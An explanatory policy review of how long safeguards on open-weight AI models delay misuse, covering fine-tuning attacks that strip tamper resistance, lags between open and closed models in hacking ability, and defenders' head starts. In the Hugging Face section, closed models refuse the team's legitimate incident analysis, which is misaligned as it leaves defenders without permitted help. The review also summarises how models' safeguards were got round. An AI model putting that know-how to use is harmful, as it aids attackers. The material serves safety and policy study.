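The best result in their experiments came from applying a method called VAA to a model called Zephyr, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.07 under any attack setting they tried. But even before the attack, the protected model answered only 43% of general ability questions correctly, compared with 66% for the unprotected one. On Qwen3, VAA did not keep harmfulness low, although the attack also destroyed much of the model's general ability. Each result comes from a single run, and a longer attack might have defeated VAA on Zephyr too.

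### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* instead aims to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Its team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. A filter flagged any document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats. The strict version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A lighter version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last part of the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

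The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that experts chose as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models regained some of this knowledge but still scored well below a model trained on unfiltered data. The team reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods.

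This seems to conflict with the November 2025 talk in which Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, said that current techniques resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of harmful fine-tuning. But he was describing methods that developers apply after the main training, such as TAR. In the same talk he credited data filtering with a roughly tenfold improvement over those methods.

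The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* were the chosen length of the test, not a measured point of failure, so they don't have to match the roughly 2,000 steps you get by multiplying a couple of hundred by ten. The amount of training per step also varies. Each step in *Deep Ignorance* used 16 passages of text, while each step in Zloczower and colleagues' attack used eight shorter examples.

Other reviews agree about the methods applied after training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, write that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo attempts to make a model unlearn something, and that filtering looks more robust. In their August 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several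 hundred steps.

Filtering has a weakness that counting fine-tuning steps doesn't measure. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity on blocked topics, prevented this. But none of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

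Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. It can remove specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it does little to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Even for knowledge, success seems to depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss.

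### Why removing information guarantees nothing

In a University of Oxford announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Rosati and colleagues challenged that idea in October 2026, when they proved that removing information from a model can't by itself guarantee a long recovery time.

Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. The weights may contain no information about a dangerous dataset that the developer left out of training, and outputs unrelated to the right answers contain no information about those answers. Neither fact determines how quickly the model would learn the dataset or the answers if trained on them.

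One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The input X is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is X itself. The model outputs a·X, where *a* is its only weight. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1. The model is then right every time, so its recovery time is one step.

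Now suppose the model outputs *a*·*b*·X. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step again restores the ability. With both weights at 0, the same attack never changes anything, because adjusting either weight alone makes no difference to the output. Both versions output 0, so their outputs don't show that they respond differently to training.

The same is true of large models, because models with different weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of one small language model that had unlearned a task in an equivalent form, which cut the training needed to recover the task from 280 steps to 25. They then tried this method on the *Deep Ignorance* models, with three runs of 293 steps for each version.

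| Version of the model | Steps to reach 60% on the training material | Final score on the training material | Final score on new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model with rewritten weights did as well as the unfiltered one on the material used for fine-tuning. The rewriting takes little compute and no extra training data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights happened to be written.

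Their results don't fully support that claim. An attacker wants a model that can answer new questions, and on those the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, down from almost 15. There were only three runs, and their scores varied by several points, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the filtered model had been rewritten to learn faster and the unfiltered model had not. The attack lasted only 293 steps, so it doesn't show what would have happened after 10,000.

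The result still weakens the case for relying on filtering alone, because an easy change removed more than half of filtering's advantage on new material. The last row of the table also shows a problem with testing, since the unfiltered model had lost no information but looked more resistant than the filtered one after rewriting. A developer could get a high step count this way without making the model any safer against an attacker who knows how to undo the change.

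### From steps to hours and dollars

A computer does nearly all the work in ten thousand training steps. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 12 billion billion operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in just under nine hours. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the bill is about $26. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, since an attacker can spread the work over many chips.

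Copy protection on a game has to last about twelve weeks to save nearly all of the revenue at risk. A safeguard would have to withstand about 2.3 million fine-tuning steps, more than 230 times the length of the *Deep Ignorance* test, for computing time alone to delay an attacker that long on one chip. The chip time would cost about $6,000, and ten chips would finish in little more than a week for the same total. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but running the test's 10,000 steps on a model with ten times as many parameters would still cost only about $260.

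*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its step count isn't large in absolute terms either, because anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. It presents the difficulty of finding good training material as a more promising obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and the paper suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the harmless stand-in material in WMDP.

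The need to assemble a dataset is a more promising barrier than computing time, but nobody has measured it. The $200,000 covered test questions as well as training text, and the team acknowledges that researchers don't know how the effort spent on a dataset affects an attack's success. The cost also falls mainly on the first attacker, because the material can be reused on the next filtered model.

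### From a step count to safeguard life

A safeguard's lifetime starts on the day the model is released, long before the training run that a laboratory measures. Someone skilled enough has to take an interest in the model, gather material, find a method that works and share the result in a form others can run. Suppose it takes 30 days for such a person to take an interest, ten days to prepare, nine hours to train the model and five days to share it. The safeguard then lasts about 45 days. Doubling the number of training steps it can withstand would add nine hours, while doubling the preparation time would add ten days.

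A safeguard that takes more steps to remove therefore lasts only slightly longer because of the extra computing time. It lasts much longer if the work becomes so awkward or expensive that fewer people attempt it. Few hobbyists have a reason to restore a model's missing knowledge of virology, so a filter might last for months even if a specialist could defeat it in a day, as long as the specialist didn't share the result.

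Laboratory counts can understate or overstate how long a safeguard delays misuse. They can understate it because testers start with the data, code and hardware in place, which a newcomer may spend weeks assembling. A model that has regained its score on a multiple-choice test may also be of little practical help to someone planning an attack. But the counts can overstate the delay because testers usually try a limited set of attacks on the safeguard, while real attackers can keep inventing new ones for as long as the model is in circulation. An attacker who gives the model a search tool may not need to restore the missing knowledge at all.

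The developers of most popular models don't report even a step count. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. They found no mention of training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published results from harmful fine-tuning before release, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They found no mention of such tests in the reports for the image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes. They caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them.

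Their survey covers models that were popular in October 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab has since described a fine-tuning study of its Inkling model. Both companies' studies measure how dangerous a model could become in an attacker's hands, not how long a safeguard would delay the attacker. To estimate the delay, a developer would also have to publish how much training, data and expert time its testers needed, and then record when the first working uncensored copy appeared.

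## How soon attackers get an equal model elsewhere, and who is left waiting

A safeguard stops delaying misuse once attackers can get an equally capable model without one, even if nobody ever removes the safeguard. Researchers can tell when such a model becomes available more easily than when misuse occurs, because developers announce releases and testers can give open and closed models the same tasks. Most of the careful measurements concern hacking, where the best open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models about four to seven months older.

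### Measuring the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding a closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a program does from its compiled code. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need someone with ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

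AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One of these, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older, and that gap is the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier, so the range describes only GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is just bad at following a long plan.

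In 2025, AISI estimated from internal tests that the lag was six to ten months. It has probably shrunk, but Commey points out that AISI hasn't published the 2025 results model by model, so outsiders can't check how much depends on which models came out that year.

Other testers get similar figures. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but closer in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. A study summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals, and found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

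The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking benchmarks into one index. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3's score at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

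Epoch's figure looks longer than AISI's partly because it counts back from October, when Lee and Barry published it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the lag between releases is four to six months. The count from October measures how far behind open models are at the moment and grows every day until a better one comes out, but an attacker waiting for a substitute already had one when GLM-5.3 was released.

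The lag also depends on the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months for general ability in October 2025, and about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly in September 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the general lag at four months since January. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so none of these figures shows how long a would-be bioterrorist would have to wait.

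### Two newer models

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious result in the test, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The best US models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

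On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models complete it in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can afford to run a model ten times doesn't need one that usually succeeds, as long as the failures don't hurt him. On a real network, though, failed attempts might set off alarms. The simulation doesn't capture that risk, because it has no defenders and no penalty for activity they could detect.

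GLM-5.3 came closer to the frontier, although how close depends on the test. Axios reported that it scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag on that task. The figures appear to be Z.ai's own. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

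In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because it could build complete attacks by itself. They concluded that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, about five months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

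The best closed models have improved again since then. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open-weight models lag by the same amount as before, counting from the announcement, they will be able to do this between April and July 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its figures can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

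### How soon one open model replaces another

All these lags measure how long an open model takes to match a closed one. The effective delay from a safeguard on an open-weight model depends instead on when another open-weight model reaches the same level without a working safeguard, which can happen much sooner.

Suppose Z.ai had given GLM-5.2 a perfect safeguard against hacking in June 2026. Kimi K3's weights came out four to eight weeks later. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both of the institutes' tests, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.3 followed about a month after K3 with safeguards of its own, but Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The perfect safeguard would therefore have delayed hackers by one to three months, depending on which of the newer models they could run.

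That is a best case, because GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model for hacking when it came out. A safeguard on a weaker model would have made no difference to anyone who could run GLM-5.2 instead. Attackers had little trouble with the limits GLM-5.2 actually had. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on 25 June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the limits were to get round, and that some had got the model to explain how.

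One summer is a small sample, and three strong releases in three months may be unusual. The wait could be longer in biology if fewer developers build models with the relevant knowledge. Nobody has published a comparable series of tests.

### What release dates leave out

Some attackers have to wait longer after an equal model is released because they lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Commey observes that people without such equipment may be far from able to use a model they can download. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip catch up with the performance of the most capable models within a year. A criminal with a gaming computer might therefore wait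 about twice as long as one who can rent a data centre.

Other attackers don't have to wait for an open release. They can steal a closed model's weights, or buy access through a middleman who hides their identity. A well-funded group can also distil the model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. Distillation may help explain why open models follow closed ones so closely, but the copies may be weaker at the skills attackers need. The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results at building attacks.

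Comparing release dates also leaves out what the attacker wants to do, which may not require the best model. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models were far ahead by then, but GLM-5.3 was still capable enough to endanger Firefox users.

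The older model can even be cheaper to use. At advertised rates, a full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and these prices don't include the attacker's own time.

### Who finds a substitute first

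Defenders also need capable AI models, and some of them have fewer ways to get one than a criminal gang does. Commey models this difference mathematically, with sophisticated and opportunistic attackers and a scattered population of defenders made up of organisations and software maintainers. A planner can keep the AI model on the developer's servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any restrictions.

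If the developer withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes a constant rate λ, so the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt) and the average wait is 1/λ years. The starting values of λ are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

Attackers can get an equal model by several routes, and the rates for those routes add up. Suppose that, on average, an equally capable open-weight model takes six months to appear, getting access through a middleman takes a year, and a successful theft takes two years. The rates are then 2, 1 and 0.5 a year, or 3.5 in total, so the average wait for whichever comes first is just under three and a half months. Measuring only the lag between releases would give six months.

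Commey then adds up how much time each group can expect to have the capability, counting later time for less. With a discount rate ρ, the total is:

**A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))**

A group's access (A) always increases with the rate at which it finds substitutes (λ), so withholding a model leaves sophisticated adversaries with more access than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and the defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months.

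This result is about access, and it doesn't follow that the developer should publish the weights. Publishing gives the capability to everyone still waiting. After one year, at the starting rates, that would be 39% of the sophisticated adversaries and 50% of the defenders, so defenders gain more. But it would also include nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other way to get the capability. And adversaries would gain more than defenders if the model were much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publishing still helps adversaries more because each one gets five times as much out of the model as a defender does.

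Commey's full model also includes misuse by opportunists, the spread of defensive work, the other benefits of access and the drawback that released weights can't be recalled. At the starting values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years, which is slightly better than publishing the weights immediately with safeguards. Over 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start in 31%, withholding the weights in 18% and publishing them nearly unrestricted in 7%.

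Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the model's parts interact, so those percentages are not probabilities. Widening the input ranges raised the share for withholding from 18% to 32%, almost level with the share for safeguarded weights. The useful part of the model is its list of things that still need measuring, including how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders take to find a substitute.

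### Whether defenders finish in time

A head start protects people only if they finish using it before attackers catch up. Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender gets protection into place, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that the defender finishes before both the substitute and the public release is:

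**P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))**

The fraction is the defender's chance of beating the adversary in a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the public release ends the race. With μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a one-year window, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the part in brackets is 1 − e^(−3.45), or 0.968. Their product is 0.70.

| Defender's average time to deploy | Adversary's average wait for a substitute | Head start | Chance that the defender finishes first |
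|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 1 year | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 42% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 4.8 months | 5 months (λ = 2.4) | 1 year | 51% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% |

In the last case, even an unlimited head start would raise the chance only to one in nine, because the adversary nearly always finds a substitute first. A longer head start helps when it would otherwise end before the adversary finds a substitute. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, and at Commey's starting rates about one in eleven would finish in that time.

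The table's five-month wait is close to the measured release lag. But a constant rate describes that lag poorly, since it makes an equal model as likely to appear in the first week as in the twentieth. If the substitute always took exactly five months, the defender's chance would be 65% instead of 51%. Commey also warns against treating the release lag as the adversary's wait, for the reasons already given.

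### When a removable safeguard is worthwhile

Most of this concerns withholding a whole model, but Commey also compares publishing weights with and without safeguards. The safeguards deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse, whose harm per year is *m*. They also slow defensive work by a fraction *f*. Let *d* be the defensive capability that open weights provide and β the harm that each unit of it prevents. The safeguards are worthwhile when:

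**(δm − βfd + b₁ − b₂)/ρ + I₂ − I₁ > 0**

Here *b* is the other yearly benefits of a release, and *I* is the one-off expected loss from weights that nobody can recall. Subscript 1 marks the release with safeguards, and subscript 2 marks the release without them.

Commey's starting values put the deterred misuse at 0.38 a year, in arbitrary units, and the lost benefits at 0.06. If β is 1, slower defensive work subtracts another 0.20. That leaves a net gain of about 0.13 a year, which is worth 0.37 over time, and the difference in one-off losses adds 0.14. The total is 0.51, so the safeguards are worthwhile. They would still be worthwhile if they deterred anything more than about a third of opportunistic misuse, and Commey assumes they deter 62%.

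The formula does not account for how long a safeguard lasts. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards immediately and that the opportunists they deter stay deterred for good. If the deterrence instead lasted three months, until uncensored copies were easy to find, while the burden on legitimate users continued, the formula would give about −0.50. On these illustrative numbers, a removable safeguard is worth having because some people never take the trouble to get around it, and a short delay alone would not justify it.

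The safeguard could keep hindering defenders, as assumed, even though they can download the uncensored copy too. A hospital's security team may not be allowed to run a model that an anonymous stranger has altered, while a ransomware gang has no such rule. The safeguard would then delay the hospital longer than the gang, as withholding the model can.

### Saxe's case against restriction

The restrictions on closed models in 2026 left many defenders waiting. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview admitted Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and dozens of others. Few small hospitals or volunteer maintainers could expect to be admitted. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in June the US government issued an order against Anthropic that suspended access even for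 the company's own non-citizen employees, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that such policies make people less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, as companies learn when they hire testers to try. Because defenders are losing, they have more to gain from AI and more reason to adopt it quickly.

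Saxe adds that attackers avoid closed models because developers watch for abuse and block it. Attackers can take an open-weight model a few months behind the closed ones, strip out its safety training and fine-tune it for hacking, which may make it more useful to them than a closed model. Restricting closed models would then mostly keep them from defenders. Saxe wants developers to offer closed models widely, monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse.

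Saxe's argument for open weights is partly geopolitical. If American companies stop publishing strong models, Saxe expects much of the democratic world to run Chinese ones on its servers, and considers this more dangerous than the help American weights would give attackers. Saxe also thinks the United States and China could not cooperate closely enough to stop these abilities from spreading.

Saxe argues persuasively that elite attackers gain little from one more model. The argument is weaker for less skilled attackers. If a skilled team can already break in anywhere, a new model most helps people without that skill, who are also the people a safeguard is most likely to stop. Saxe replies that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years and "the sky has not fallen". That was reasonable evidence on 1 July, but it predates GLM-5.3, which came out two months later.

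Nathan Lambert initially drew a similar conclusion from GLM-5.3, an open model at roughly the level of Mythos Preview. More than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign that much had changed. By 30 October a run of serious software flaws had come to light, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but was "nervous about it". Lambert had written that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, but now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. To cause harm with a working browser attack, somebody still has to build a malicious website and get people to visit it. These steps take time, so little visible change in the first month is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

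### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest example of a safeguard delaying a defender is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent got into parts of the company's systems. Commey pieced the case together from the two companies' accounts. Hugging Face's team wanted AI agents to help it go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the attack, and find which passwords and keys it had exposed. The closed models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team finished the job by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data about the attack inside the company.

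OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards while testing hacking ability. The break-in therefore doesn't show that selling ordinary access to closed models caused it, or that publishing the model's weights would have prevented it. It also isn't evidence of how quickly attackers find substitutes, because criminals didn't use an open-weight model.

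It is also limited evidence that open models are better for defence. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, and nobody gave the same data to several models to see how often each would help. We don't know how long it would have taken to persuade a provider to lift the block, or how much slower the team would have been without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it hosts more AI models than anyone and knows how to run them. Most hospitals would have been stuck after the first refusal.

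GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it refused so little, which complicates the case for open-weight safeguards. A version that firmly refused anything resembling an attack might have failed the team as the closed models did, at least until someone removed the refusals. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that the hosted ones reject. Commey suggests that providers could also offer identified emergency responders a special mode, with records of everything they do. A developer can switch such a mode on for one hospital and off again afterwards, whereas an open-weight model has to come with the same refusals for the hospital and for the gang attacking it.

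## Whether defenders use the time they are given

The security industry had conventions for delaying attackers well before AI could hack. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later, so that the vendor can write a fix, or patch, before most attackers know about the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the company's work with selected defenders, gives the usual delay as 90 days from discovery. If the vendor releases a patch sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

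### How long to keep a flaw secret

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a public body should keep a software flaw secret when the vendor decides how fast to patch it. The vendor pays the full cost of patching quickly but bears only part of the loss when attackers break into its customers' systems, so it tends to patch later than is best for society. The public body can correct this by shortening the secrecy period, because an unpatched flaw costs the vendor more once it is public.

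A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a patch costs the vendor $1 million divided by the number of weeks it takes, so a 10-week patch costs $100,000 and a 20-week patch costs $50,000. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who find it on their own do $10,000 of damage a week. Once it is public, the damage rises to $100,000 a week until the patch is out. The vendor loses business worth a quarter of all the damage.

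| Secret period | Vendor patches after | Cost of the patch | Damage to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 weeks | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 weeks | 10 weeks | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 weeks | 6.3 weeks | $158,000 | $183,000 | $341,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes twice as long as it should to fix the flaw. A ten-week deadline corrects this, but a five-week deadline is worse than none because missing it costs the vendor less than meeting it. Customers then spend more than a week exposed to every attacker who has read about the flaw.

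In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, studied real vendors and found that they were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in other companies' products and normally publishes them after 90 days. It reported in 2022 that vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline, so better tools may explain part of the improvement.

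A safeguard on an open-weight model delays misuse without giving defenders a deadline. A vendor notified by Project Zero knows which flaw to fix, that it is responsible for the fix, and when the details will be published. A hospital that may one day be attacked with an uncensored model knows none of this and has little reason to act this month instead of next. The developer could publish an estimate of how long the safeguard will last, but it can't control when attackers will break it.

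### The head start on Mythos Preview

The largest recent test of what defenders do with extra time is Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to organisations that maintain important software. According to its May report, neither Anthropic nor any other company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Defenders were meant to use the release lag, the months before an open-weight model caught up.

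Within a month, Anthropic and about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

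A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when somebody has written a patch and users have installed it. Outsiders can't track the partners' progress, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without saying who reported the flaw (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Outsiders can follow the open-source part of the project, in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 programs that much of the internet depends on. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

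| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

In June the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" in the early figures, since almost nothing had a patch. He also complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. In May Anthropic had given some reasons for the low number of patches: most of the reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. It also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that already had patches, which were 75 of the 530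 serious ones at the time. Patches for the other 455 can only have raised the average since.

The November figures started a second argument. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, a period in which Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and so has some interest in the subject, but its figure is accurate. KIberblick traced the difference between 217 and 629 to what each side counts. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report, which makes 629 the better number for judging a head start.

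Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger's many duplicates are therefore not evidence of how soon an attacker would find the same flaws independently, although VulnCheck also takes them as a sign that other people are finding these flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Independent discovery would be a serious problem, because secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the flaw.

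### Why the patches came slowly

Between May and November, maintainers patched about 23 of the reported flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. At their patching rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if no more came in.

The real backlog is smaller because some of the reports are wrong, though somebody still has to read them to find that out. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total, and nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without such a check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl and received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity,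 and VulnCheck lists the other nine as still undecided.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The reasoning about deadlines doesn't cover this case. A vendor can hurry by spending more money, but a volunteer with a full-time job and 45 unread reports can do little to meet a deadline.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. When Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model already on general sale, about 30 times the weekly rate for the open-source reports. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two groups of flaws may differ a lot in difficulty. Anthropic attributes the faster patching to companies fixing their own software, while open-source patches usually had to go through volunteers. Defenders therefore gain much more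 from a delay when the person who learns of a flaw can also fix it.

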